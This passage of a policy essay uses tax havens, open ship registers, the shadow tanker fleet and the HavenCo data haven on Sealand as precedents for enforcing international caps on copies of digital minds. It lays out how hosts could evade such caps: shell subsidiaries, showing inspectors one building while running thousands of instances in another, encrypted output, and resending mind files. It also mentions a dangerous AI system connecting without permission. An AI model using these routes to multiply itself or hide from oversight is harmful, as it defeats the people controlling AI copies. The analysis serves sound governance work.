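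A coalition trying to cap copies should expect a similar request from its strongest member. A government with its own rules on copying might insist that its companies follow only those rules. If the coalition agreed and those rules were looser, a French accounting firm, for example, would have a reason to seek an American parent company.

### Which countries become havens

*Which countries become tax havens* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) counts about 15% of countries as tax havens. They tend to be small and rich. Well-governed countries are much more likely to be havens than badly governed ones, even after accounting for other differences between them. Most havens are on the edges of large markets, as Switzerland and the Caribbean islands are, according to Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens*.

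Tax haven customers are probably paying for good government. Someone who hides money in a country with corrupt courts may never get it back. An owner who sent a valuable mind file abroad would have the same worry and would want honest judges and a government that kept its promises for years. So a copy haven might well look more like Singapore than like a lawless state. Such a country would also have respectable businesses to lose if the coalition put pressure on it.

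Small countries have an advantage as tax havens that they may not have as copy havens. A small country gains from a low tax rate because the foreign money it attracts can easily outweigh what it gives up on its own few taxpayers. Copies need a permissive law, but also chips and electricity, which a small country may be short of. Even in bank reporting, the biggest remaining gap is the United States, a large country that is hard to pressure.

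### Counting copies against their owner

Most countries tax their residents' worldwide income. A coalition could write a copy cap the same way, so that instances abroad counted against their owner's quota at home. If the accounting firm, with its quota of 100 instances, sent its mind file to a haven and had 10,000 instances working for it there, it would be breaking its own country's law, even if the haven allowed them. No government has adopted such a rule, so how well it would work can only be inferred from the tax cases.

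Unlike a cap that stops at the border, the rule removes the firm's reason for going abroad without requiring the haven to change its law or the coalition to send anyone there. The nationality principle, which lets states regulate their own companies anywhere, would probably support the rule.

The coalition would have to count time as well as copies. Banks report an account's year-end balance, which is good enough for savings, but a host could stop 10,000 instances on 31 December and restart them on 1 January. Counting instance-hours would prevent this. A quota of 100 instances running all year is 876,000 instance-hours, which 10,000 instances would use up in less than four days.

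Ownership would cause more trouble. In 2005 the European Union introduced a tax on interest that its residents earned in havens, but the tax didn't apply to accounts in the names of companies. The recorded share of Swiss deposits belonging to Europeans dropped sharply that year, and the share belonging to other financial centres rose by about as much. Faye and colleagues attribute this to Europeans putting their accounts in the names of shell companies. A firm could get around an owner's quota in the same way, by setting up 100 subsidiaries and claiming 100 quotas, unless the law treated the whole group as one owner.

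The firm could also sell the mind file to an unrelated company in the haven and buy finished tax returns from it. The 10,000 instances would then belong to a foreign company with no quota. The coalition might still count them against the firm that buys their work, but it would then need to know how many instances had produced everything its residents bought from abroad. Hanson's method of estimating a workforce from its output might give a fair guess for tax returns, but it would work much less well for films or software. A haven-owned company whose only connection to the coalition was its customers there would escape the cap altogether unless the coalition also restricted imports.

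If the copies are people, a quota can't simply count them against their owners. An emulation living freely in the haven owns herself, so she would count against nobody's quota. The quota would have to apply to whoever received the earnings from the copies' work, which in the case of Ines's copies was the host.

A scheme modeled on the minimum tax could give a haven good reason to help tax copies, but hardly any reason to help enforce a cap. Suppose the coalition charges firms $20 an hour for every instance above their quota, wherever it runs, and subtracts anything they have already paid to the haven. A haven that charges one cent an hour collects $876,000 a year from the accounting firm's 10,000 instances. It could raise its charge to $20 at no extra cost to the firm, and would then collect about $1.75 billion. The firm would keep copying because it would still make $9 an hour from each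 instance. Under a strict cap, the firm would have to shut the instances down, and the haven would collect nothing.

### Where money and minds differ

A Swiss account can contain shares in a French company whose factories have never left France. Only the record of who owns the shares has moved, which is why a place as small as Guernsey can hold so much foreign wealth. A digital mind, by contrast, works only while a machine is computing it. The 10,000 accountants might occupy as many as 10,000 advanced chips, which somebody would have to buy, house and power. Bank reporting rules are similarly looser for companies that run an actual business, because their designers thought staff and premises were harder to relocate. So copies should be slower to move than money, and much easier to find once they have moved.

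Digital minds may be harder to count than bank deposits. A bank has to know how much money each customer has because it owes them that money, but a company that rents out computers doesn't have to know what its customers run on them. An inspector who found a building full of chips would still need to work out whether they were running 10,000 digital accountants or a weather forecast.

Moving money also leaves the total unchanged. If a Frenchman sends $1 million to Singapore, he has $1 million less in France. But the accounting firm can send its mind file to a haven, keep its 100 instances at home and start 10,000 more abroad. A cap could therefore lead to more copies outside the coalition than it prevented inside. Leakage could hardly have exceeded 100% under the bank treaties, but there is no such limit for copies.

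Complying was easier for tax evaders than it would be for firms running illegal copies. The owner of a secret account could declare it, pay the tax and leave the money where it was, but a firm that confessed to 10,000 extra instances would have to stop running them, and those instances might be people. Governments could offer an amnesty, as several did for tax evaders, but firms might then make extra copies in the hope of another amnesty. They might also make extra copies if the coalition took in minds from a haven.

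A finance ministry can also be satisfied with a system that still misses about a quarter of offshore wealth. Like Hughes's speed limit, a cap meant to protect wages could still work with that much evasion, but one meant for security could not.

The tax reforms were slow, too. Eight years passed between the G20's threat in 2009 and the first automatic exchanges in 2017. Offshore wealth barely changed as a share of world output over that period, so governments had time to recover from a failed first attempt. By contrast, the haven in the earlier example, whose output doubles every month, would overtake the coalition within a year.

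## Flags of convenience: ships under lenient registers

A ship resembles a running instance more than a bank account does, because it is a machine with a physical location. But its owner can change the law that applies on board by registering it in another country, without changing the crew, cargo or route. Shipowners have done this on a huge scale since the Second World War. Other governments never stopped them, but they found a way to enforce many of their own rules on these ships. Shipping is therefore an encouraging precedent for a coalition that wants to cap copies, although it has also provided a discouraging one since 2022.

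### How a ship gets its law

No country owns the high seas, so international law assigns each ship to the country that registers it, known as its flag state. The flag state is responsible for enforcing rules on safety, pollution and working conditions aboard. On the high seas, other countries may not stop the ship without special grounds, such as suspected piracy. A tanker with a Greek owner, a Filipino crew and a Liberian registration is therefore under Liberian law in mid-ocean.

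Each state decides which ships to register. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, describes the growth after the Second World War of open registers, which accept foreign owners. Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted shipowners with lower taxes and lighter rules. Owners could also hire cheaper crews from other countries, and trade unions objected that nobody would police safety or working conditions. Selling registration to foreign shipowners resembles Delaware's trade in company charters. Private firms run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and the governments earn revenue from ships that may never visit.

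*Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD, reports that at the start of 2026 Liberia's register had 447 million tons of deadweight (the weight its ships can carry), Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million. Together the three had about 44% of the world's 2.5 billion tons. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registers at 55%.

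The ships' owners live in other countries. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), Greeks own more tonnage than any other nationality and keep 88% of it under foreign flags. The share is 84% for Japanese owners and 70% worldwide.

Tax havens attract a far smaller share of both household wealth and multinationals' foreign profits. Almost every shipowner is a business with lawyers, and changing flags mostly takes paperwork. An accounting firm could move nearly as easily by renting machines from a host in a haven, as long as the host already had the chips.

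### The "genuine link"

In 1956 the International Law Commission proposed that a ship must have a "genuine link" to its flag state for other states to recognise its nationality. Governments put the phrase into treaties on the law of the sea in 1958 and 1982, but they left out the condition on recognition and never defined the link. One common suggestion was that residents of the flag state should own most of the ship, which would have ruled out much of the Liberian fleet.

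The question reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in a case about the *Saiga*, a tanker that supplied oil to fishing boats off the coast of Guinea under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinean authorities attacked the ship, arrested its captain and convicted him of breaking customs laws, according to Quimbee's *The M/V “Saiga” (No. 2) (St. Vincent v. Guinea)*, a summary for law students. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the flag, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator and so could not control the ship.

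ITLOS rejected this argument in *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999). It held that the link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that a weak link does not entitle other states to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control may report it to the flag state. A ruling for Guinea would have cast doubt on most of the world's shipping. Treves, a judge of the tribunal, observed that all but two of the cases it had decided by then concerned ships that had changed flags and had only modest connections with their new flag state.

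A coalition would probably have similar difficulty if it tried to disregard a haven's licence on the grounds that the accounting firm had no real connection with the haven. It could still punish the firm, which is a national of a member state.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks lawyers have worried too much about whether small states are able to control foreign-owned ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands do so through offices in major ports, specialist inspection companies and the power to strike bad ships off the register. He is more concerned about states that are able but unwilling, which the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List calls "flags of deceit" when they knowingly shelter ships that break sanctions. He argues that other states may refuse to respect such a state's exclusive jurisdiction, even though the registration remains valid. This is one lawyer's proposal, and he accepts that a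 government's intent may be hard to prove.

It would be harder still to use against a copy haven. A flag state that fails to control its ships is violating a treaty duty, but no treaty obliges any country to limit copies, so a haven could license 10,000 digital accountants without breaking any commitment.

### Inspecting ships in port

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European governments began inspecting foreign ships under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. The agreement now has 27 active members, including Canada, and one suspended member, Russia. Similar agreements among other groups of countries cover most of the world's coasts.

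A ship in Rotterdam is on Dutch territory, so Dutch inspectors can board it whatever flag it flies. They check it against international conventions, including those on fire safety, pollution and crew conditions. If the defects are serious, they detain the ship until the owner fixes them, and the owner pays for the repairs and loses income for each day in port. Members of the Paris MoU can ban a ship that is detained too often. They also record every inspection in a shared database, so an inspector in Spain can see what one in Denmark found. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 688 ended in detention, and 19 bans.

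The governments that wrote the main shipping conventions anticipated that a country might try to spare its ships by refusing to sign. MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, requires members to apply its rules to visiting ships from non-member countries as far as necessary to ensure "no more favourable treatment". The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 has a similar clause. A shipowner therefore gains nothing in a strict port by choosing the flag of a country that hasn't joined.

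The Paris Memorandum also publishes a white, a grey and a black list of flags. It assumes that 7% of inspections may reasonably end in detention and allows for chance. If a flag's ships have had N inspections over three years, the two limits are:

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. Liberian ships had 6,319 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives limits of about 408 and 476. Inspectors detained 276, so Liberia is comfortably on the white list. These are the figures for some of the flags:

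| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The standard is not very demanding. Panama is on the white list even though its detention rate is well above the average of about 4%. But the lists do identify the worst flags. Ships under the ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections but a fifth of detentions over the three years.

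### Whether lenient flags improved

The three biggest open registers now do reasonably well in port inspections, and a good record is worth money to them. Only ships from white-listed flags can qualify as low risk, which spares them some inspections. Accepting dangerous ships makes a register's flag less attractive to other shipowners, so the register has a reason to expel those ships. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one bad mark on 19 criteria. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, but it relies partly on the ports' own statistics.

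However, the Paris MoU's detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the organization could not trace the increase to any particular kind of defect. Ships have been getting older, which might explain part of it. In the Black Sea the rate reached 9.07% in 2025, the highest under the present inspection system, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. But the Paris black list had 14 flags in 2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, and has 10 now.

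Detention rates are also an awkward measure of success, because they rise both when ships get worse and when inspectors get better at choosing which ships to board. Accident rates would be a better test. The Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris Memorandum claims that its inspections have helped to eliminate substandard ships, citing a falling accident rate that is strongly correlated with detentions (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). However, the organisation is assessing its own work, and better ship design or stricter insurers could have produced the same trend. The evidence supports the view that lenient flags can be respectable, but it doesn't show how much port inspections contributed.

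Port inspections made the open registers stricter only about things inspectors checked, such as fire doors and lifeboats. The registers continued to offer low taxes, and the 15% minimum tax on multinationals exempts most income from international shipping.

Inspectors also look at how owners treat their crews. About 10% of the defects that the Paris inspectors found in 2025 concerned seafarers' health, medical care and welfare. In a campaign on wages and employment contracts in late 2024, they checked 3,863 ships and detained 30 of them over those matters. A Dutch inspector can therefore protect a Filipino sailor from a Greek employer on a Liberian ship. This may be the best precedent for a coalition that wants to keep digital minds in a haven from having bad lives, since the inspector's power doesn't depend on the worker's nationality or on the flag state's willingness to enforce the rules.

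### Tankers that avoid strict ports

In December 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Union stopped most imports of Russian crude oil by sea. Together with the other G7 countries, it also barred its insurers and shipping companies from handling Russian crude sold elsewhere for more than $60 a barrel. Refiners in India and China kept buying Russian crude, so Russia needed tankers that could operate without Western insurance or ports. It used what journalists call the shadow fleet, which also carries Iranian and Venezuelan oil. Most of these tankers are old, and many have obscure owners and doubtful insurance.

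Estimates of its size vary with the definition:

- Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz of about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's tanker fleet.
- Morgan (2026), in *Russia’s Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement*, gives a figure of more than 700 ships, which carry roughly 75% of Russia's sanctioned crude exports.
- The European Union had 444 ships on its list in October 2025, according to hirado.hu's *Szabadon engedték a francia hatóságok a feltartóztatott orosz tankerhajót* (2025), a Hungarian news report. By July 2026 it had sanctioned nearly 700, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*.
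- Ukraine's government had identified 1,404 vessels by May 2026 (The Kyiv Independent's *EU forces board suspected Russian shadow fleet tanker in Mediterranean, Kallas says* (2026)).

Port inspectors rarely check these ships, which load in Russia, unload in Asia and sail past Europe without stopping. International law lets foreign ships pass peacefully through a country's coastal waters, and the Paris MoU admits that its inspection system misses ships that never call at its members' ports.

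Western governments therefore put pressure on the registers. Panama, which depends on respectable customers, began expelling shadow tankers. Lloyd's List reports that ships moved from mainstream registers to small and often fake ones. Gabon had hired a company in the United Arab Emirates to run its register, and by 2024 the register was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025, but a few months later Cavalcanti de Mello Filho found no sign that it had changed its practices. The government of Comoros, by contrast, took its register back from private operators.

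This repeats the pattern of the bank treaties, when deposits moved to havens that had not yet signed. Shipowners could also falsely claim a flag, an option bank customers lacked. The tanker *Midas* was sailing under Panama's flag when it loaded oil at a Russian port in May 2026. Later that month the United States sanctioned it for carrying Iranian crude. By July it had been renamed *Midag* and was falsely claiming the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, plans to finish guidelines on ship registration in 2027 to help deal with such fraud, but UNCTAD notes that they won't be binding.

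### What the boardings changed

A ship under a false flag risks being boarded, because the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. Persuading a register to expel a ship can therefore remove the ship's protection from boarding. In June 2026 Cameroon, under European pressure, removed the tanker *Smyrtos* and about 35 other vessels from its register. Within days British marines boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel.

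European forces boarded several such tankers in 2025 and 2026, with different results:

| Tanker | Boarding | Problem with its flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boracay* | France, September 2025 | Benin's flag, but no papers to prove it | France released it within a week and summoned the captain to court |
| *Smyrtos* | Britain, June 2026 | Cameroon had expelled it | Britain held it at anchor and opened an investigation |
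| *Midag* | EU mission, November 2026 | Falsely claimed Zimbabwe's flag | It sailed on |
| *Soufia 1* | EU mission, December 2026 | No flag | It was empty and sailed on |

The tanker *Soufia 1* had been under EU sanctions for almost two years when Spanish commandos boarded it in the Arabian Sea. PortNews' *EU expands Russian shadow fleet crackdown with first Indian Ocean tanker boarding* (2026) cites an estimate that the ship had carried more than 12 million barrels of Iranian, Russian and Venezuelan oil in recent years.

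The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) reports that European countries have often let tankers go once the courts had dealt with their paperwork. The right to board a ship does not automatically include a right to keep it. A government that does keep one has to pay for its upkeep and decide what to do with the oil and the crew. A coalition that took over a data centre would have similar problems, and it might also be responsible for 10,000 minds that would stop running if nobody paid for the electricity.

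European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers in 2026, according to a Reuters count cited in Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026). French authorities said in 2025 that 10 to 15 of these ships passed Brittany every day. The fleet had about 700 ships, so each ship's chance of being seized in a given year was around 2%. If a tanker were worth $40 million and earned an extra $5 million a voyage for carrying oil that other ships refuse (both figures are invented), its expected loss from seizure would be $800,000 a year, less than the extra earnings from one voyage.

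The boardings may still have raised Russia's transport costs, and they gave registers a reason to avoid shadow tankers. But there is no good evidence that the boardings reduced Russian oil exports, and Russia has threatened to seize foreign ships in return.

### Why ports succeeded and boardings struggled

A container ship that sails between Rotterdam and Shanghai needs proper fire doors to unload in Rotterdam, and it still has them when it reaches Shanghai. One strict port on the route is enough to make the ship safer everywhere. The owner can afford to comply because the doors cost a small fraction of what the ship earns, and the ship can still carry a full load.

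Russia wants to sell its oil and Indian and Chinese refiners want to buy it, so a shadow tanker can make the trip without calling at a strict port such as Rotterdam. The coalition can catch the ship only as it passes by. Sanctions on banks and refiners in third countries can make the trade more expensive, but the coalition also has little leverage when the buyer is a very large country.

For a copy haven, the equivalent of a port is the point where its digital minds sell their work to the coalition or connect to its networks. The coalition could require any foreign host to register before selling to its members, report how many instances it runs and admit inspectors. American drug regulators already inspect foreign factories that export medicine to the United States. Members could share their findings and publish lists of good and bad havens. A "no more favourable treatment" clause would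 hold foreign hosts to the same limits as domestic ones, whether or not their governments had joined.

This might work well for rules about how hosts treat digital minds. A host could let instances refuse work, or store them instead of deleting them, and still sell as much as before. But to comply with a limit on numbers, it would have to give up most of its business. On the earlier figures, a host that accepts a limit of 100 instances makes $2,900 an hour from selling to the coalition. If buyers elsewhere pay only $10 an hour for the same work, 10,000 instances make a profit of $90,000 an hour. A host with no other business in the coalition would stop selling there.

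The host might also run 100 instances in one building for the coalition's inspectors to see and 10,000 in another for everyone else, whereas a ship is either safe or unsafe. To get the effect of the fire doors, the coalition would have to count every instance the host and its affiliates ran anywhere, including those with no customers in the coalition.

### When the visit is only data

Unlike a supertanker arriving in Rotterdam, the work of 10,000 digital accountants can enter a country unnoticed. If each finishes one tax return an hour and a return takes up one megabyte, together they send 10 gigabytes an hour, or about 22 megabits a second, which is less than many home internet connections can carry. If the host encrypts the files, the network operator can't tell them from other encrypted traffic. An inspector at the coalition's border would see only the finished returns, which look the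 same whether 100 instances or 10,000 produced them.

Ships are also easier to recognise than mind files. Every large ship has a number from the International Maritime Organization that stays with the hull for life, which is how investigators knew that the *Midas* and the *Midag* were the same tanker. A mind file has no physical body to number, so a host that the coalition blocked could send the file to a new company and start selling again the next day. It would be better to number data centres and chips, which a host can't copy.

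Tankers in the shadow fleet transfer oil to other ships at sea to disguise where it came from. A host could likewise sell tax returns prepared by its digital minds to a respectable firm in a third country, which would resell them under its own name. The coalition would need that firm's records to find out who did the work.

The comparison with ports holds up better for services that need a constant connection to many customers. Someone who talks to a virtual friend every evening needs an account, an app and a way to pay, and the coalition can act against the companies that provide them. Such products dominate Shiller's median forecast, but they don't compete with human accountants.

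Even perfect border controls would cover only trade with the coalition. They could protect accountants from competition in their own country, but they would not help the minds in a haven that served customers elsewhere, or stop a dangerous AI system that connected without asking permission. If one large economy ran billions of copies and another bought their work, the two could trade outside the coalition as Russia and its customers do, without having to send anything through the English Channel.

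Interception would hurt copy havens less than it hurts shipowners. When Britain held the *Smyrtos*, the owner lost the use of the ship and about 600,000 barrels of oil. If a coalition enforcing the caps intercepted a mind file on its way between two havens, the sender would still have the original and could send it again.

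## HavenCo on Sealand: why a data haven failed

In 2000 a small company called HavenCo began renting out computers on Sealand, an old gun platform in the North Sea whose occupier had declared it an independent country. Customers were supposed to be able to keep data there beyond the reach of courts elsewhere. Shipowners seek lenient law in a similar way when they register ships in Liberia or Panama, but every port recognises those flags, while no government recognised Sealand. HavenCo is one of the closest precedents for a copy haven because it sold computing under a permissive local law. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012) reconstructs its history from British government files, company papers and its founders' talks.

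### The idea of a data haven

A data haven is a country where people can store or publish data that the law forbids elsewhere. The term began as a warning. In the 1970s several governments passed privacy laws for databases inside their borders, and some companies shipped their computers and tapes abroad in response. An association of German detective agencies decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Official commissions worried that some countries would offer weak privacy rules on purpose. In 1978 a British consultant, Adrian Norman, wrote a spoof business plan for a secret data store modelled on Swiss banking, and predicted that small countries would be willing to host such stores, just as they hosted tax avoiders.

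Novelists liked the idea of a data haven. In Bruce Sterling's *Islands in the Net* (1988), Grenada, Singapore and Cyprus store personal data that companies are not allowed to keep. In Neal Stephenson's *Cryptonomicon* (1999), the sultan of an oil-rich island invites entrepreneurs to build a communications centre free of copyright and other rules.

The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who hoped encryption would make censorship impossible, wanted a real data haven to protect free speech. Officials in the 1970s, by contrast, had feared data havens as a threat to privacy.

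HavenCo's founders came from this group. Sean Hastings, a programmer, had moved to the Caribbean island of Anguilla to work on online gambling, and in 1998 he met Ryan Lackey, an MIT dropout, at a conference there. Anguilla already had small data-haven companies, including one that Hastings ran. But gambling and pornography were illegal there, a court could order a company to close, and Hastings thought the island was corrupt. The two considered Pacific islands and building their own land on an underwater bank off California. They settled on Sealand, which features prominently in the book *How to Start Your Own Country*.

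### A gun platform that claimed to be a country

Britain placed Roughs Tower in the North Sea in 1942 to defend the approach to the Thames. Its 120-by-50-foot deck stands on two concrete legs, about seven miles from the port of Felixstowe. The government abandoned it in 1948.

Roy Bates, a former army major, ran an unlicensed pop station on another wartime fort while the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio. In 1966 a court fined him because that fort stood within Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles. He moved further out to Roughs Tower, got rid of a rival station's staff, and used petrol bombs to hold off their attempts to return. In September 1967 he declared the platform the Principality of Sealand, with himself as prince.

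Officials offered Bates £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. In 1968 his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged both men with firearms offences, but the judge ruled that the firearms law did not apply that far offshore. Sealand's supporters have treated the ruling as proof of independence, though the judge said Parliament could have extended the law to British citizens there and hadn't. Ministries then decided that Bates was doing no actual harm and that nothing justified using force.

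The claim to statehood has done badly since. In 1978 a German who said he had become a citizen of Sealand asked to give up his German citizenship, and a court in Cologne refused. The best-known test of statehood, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. The court held that a man-made platform is not territory, that Sealand's citizens lived their lives elsewhere, and that its government provided almost nothing a community needs. Grimmelmann finds the argument about territory weak, since people can live on the platform and it is fixed in place. But he notes that the resident population has usually been four or fewer.

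On 1 October 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles, as the law of the sea allows. It has claimed jurisdiction over Sealand ever since, without forcing a confrontation. The Bates family argues that Sealand was already a country by then, but no other country has officially recognised it.

The Cologne court objected in part that Sealand's citizens lived elsewhere. That objection would be weaker against ten thousand digital minds on a platform, because they would have no life anywhere else. But the law of the sea gives coastal states jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles out, and courts in the United States and Italy have upheld their governments' efforts to stop people from founding countries on platforms. Some experts suggested to Caviola and Saad that companies might make digital minds at sea. To avoid a coastal state's jurisdiction, those companies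 would have to operate far from land.

### What HavenCo promised and what it built

*Wired* magazine put HavenCo on its cover in the summer of 2000, and newspapers around the world repeated the story. The company said it would host almost anything except spam, hacking, child pornography and laundered drug money. If someone attacked the platform, the staff would switch off the customer's machine, perhaps destroy it, and refund the payment.

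| | Plan or claim | What HavenCo had |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | As much as $65 million by the end of the third year | Enough to cover its cash costs, but not its debts |
| Customers | Companies that wanted to keep records away from courts | About ten, mostly gambling sites |
| Staff | 19 by the end of the first year | Usually one or two people on the platform |
| Server rooms | Filled with nitrogen, so that intruders would need breathing equipment | No nitrogen, and few servers |
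| Connections | Links to several countries, with satellite as a backup | A cable to England that failed for two months, and a slow satellite link |

HavenCo's cheapest plan cost $750 a month. Ten customers at that price would have brought in $90,000 a year, and HavenCo would have needed more than 7,000 such customers to reach $65 million.

The satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. If a finished tax return takes up one megabyte, as assumed earlier, the link could have sent about 58 returns an hour, so 58 digital accountants each finishing one return an hour would have filled it. A mind file of one terabyte, a size made up for illustration, would have taken almost two years to arrive over the link, though someone could have brought it by boat instead.

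### The quarrel with the ruling family

In their business plan, HavenCo's founders listed breach of contract as the only risk from Sealand. They considered it unlikely because their staff would occupy the platform and so control it.

Hastings and his wife left within months for personal reasons, leaving Lackey in charge of the machines. HavenCo owed Sealand a series of large cash payments, which the founders had agreed to when they expected large profits. Michael Bates, by then running Sealand for his father, informally let the payments wait until late 2001. According to Lackey, an adviser to the family then began to interfere, recommending expensive and unreliable changes to the network and asking for his girlfriend in Britain to handle customers' inquiries. Lackey started adding services without telling the family.

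In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed streaming films from Sealand. He would buy the DVDs and let only one customer watch each disc at a time. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against them. After the data haven turned Tan away, Lackey decided to leave.

That November Lackey and the family agreed that Sealand would take over the company, pay its debts and issue the shares investors had never received, while he went on selling its services. He handed over control of the servers. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his personal computers. He said they owed him $220,000 and that Sealand had in effect nationalised the company. Michael Bates disputes this, saying that he too put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. Most of the detail comes from a talk Lackey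 gave in August 2003, so it is one side's version of the dispute.

HavenCo continued under the family with stricter rules. By 2007 it banned copyright infringement and any pornography that would be illegal in the European Union. Its website went offline in 2008.

### Weighing the causes

Few people needed what HavenCo sold. A company with offices in America could move its email to Sealand and claim it no longer had the messages, but a judge could order its managers to retrieve them and jail them if they refused. Gambling sites had to set up companies in the countries where they took payments, and usually rented servers there too. Criminals could hide by renting ordinary servers with stolen credit cards. People who wanted free music used file-sharing programs instead.

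Respectable countries also served as data havens for one another. American servers hosted speech that European countries ban, and European servers hosted gambling that the United States restricts. The only client HavenCo publicly confirmed, the Tibetan government in exile, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

A haven for copies might find more customers than HavenCo did. If most large countries adopted the same cap, an accounting firm could not simply move its instances to another respectable country, as publishers and casinos could. An extra instance also earns $29 an hour on the earlier figures, while a stored email earns nothing. But a judge who could jail managers for hiding email could also jail them for running 10,000 accountant instances abroad.

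Dependence on Britain and poor management made matters worse. The cable ran to England, and boats had to bring the equipment, food and drinking water. The company behind the cable service went bankrupt in the dot-com crash. Attackers could knock HavenCo's network offline for days by flooding it with traffic. Lackey estimated that its service cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land. The staff spent so much time with journalists that they lost track of customer inquiries.

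Sealand's lack of law better explains how HavenCo ended than why it stayed small. The company had attracted only about ten customers before the family took over, and better courts would not have given it more bandwidth or lower prices. They might have protected the investors and helped Lackey get paid. Some careful companies may have stayed away because they distrusted a country run by one family, though nobody seems to have asked such companies about it.

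### No government had to raid it

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), law professors Goldsmith and Wu presented HavenCo as a case of governments winning through the banks and other intermediaries that a data haven needs. Grimmelmann considers this correct but incomplete. The gambling sites' need for payment companies on land supports their view. But no government invaded the platform, cut its cable or seized its servers, and the dot-com crash did more than any state to disconnect Sealand.

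HavenCo is therefore a poor test of whether a coalition could shut down a copy haven. Britain had decided in 1968 to leave Bates alone unless he caused trouble, and a company with ten customers gave it little reason to act. Lackey expected this tolerance to have limits. He told an audience in 2002 that if Osama bin Laden were on Sealand, the United States would destroy it within minutes.

The family also turned down the film business before anyone had threatened Sealand over it, so governments did not have to intervene. Roy Bates told an interviewer in 2001 that he would do nothing anti-British. Sealand relied on Britain for protection, too, and its head of security said the same year that the British government would not allow a foreign power to take over the platform. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only man aboard and a tug fought the fire.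 The rescue services did not charge Sealand for putting it out.

Neighbouring countries would be much less tolerant of a copy haven with 10 million instances than they were of HavenCo. HavenCo shows that a small haven can fail without outside pressure, but it is not evidence about a large and profitable one.

### Why HavenCo could not sue

HavenCo helped customers avoid the laws of their own countries, but it needed international law to treat Sealand as a state, so that Britain could not close HavenCo down. It also needed Sealand's law to protect it from the Bates family.

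These needs conflicted when the family took over. Suing in Sealand was pointless because the prince headed its judiciary. A London court might have ordered the family to pay Lackey, but HavenCo would first have had to argue that British courts had authority over Sealand. Courts with that authority could also have ordered the family to hand over a customer's data. *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, Grimmelmann's post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that going to court elsewhere would have destroyed the company's business model.

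He concludes that "HavenCo failed not from too much law, but too little". Rules protect people when judges, police, voters and journalists make a ruler follow them, and a platform with a handful of residents has none of these. When Roy Bates retook Sealand in 1978, he captured a German lawyer who had helped to seize it. He considered executing the lawyer, even though Sealand's written constitution ruled out the death penalty.

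Digital minds could give a tiny state more judges and officials, since a haven could run as many copies of an honest judge as it needed. But whoever controlled the machines could shut down a judge who ruled against them and start a more obliging one.

### Is one odd venture enough?

HavenCo was a start-up run by a few inexperienced people on a rusting platform during a stock market crash, so a better-managed company in a better place might have done well. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann says only that a data haven doesn't look viable in the form HavenCo tried, using the smallest nation possible. He thinks Stephenson's fictional sultan would have a better chance because he has oil money, a large population and a working government.

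Later attempts to escape other countries' rules about data have had mixed results:

- *The Pirate Bay.* In January 2007 this Swedish file-sharing site announced that it would buy Sealand. It raised just over $20,000, while an estate agent was asking €750 million for the platform, and the talks failed. A Swedish court convicted four men connected with the site in 2009. In 2012 its operators said they had moved it to ordinary commercial servers in more than one country, whose owners did not know what they were hosting. A Swedish police raid in December 2014 took the site offline for less than two months. Secret hosting worked better for it than a haven would probably have done.
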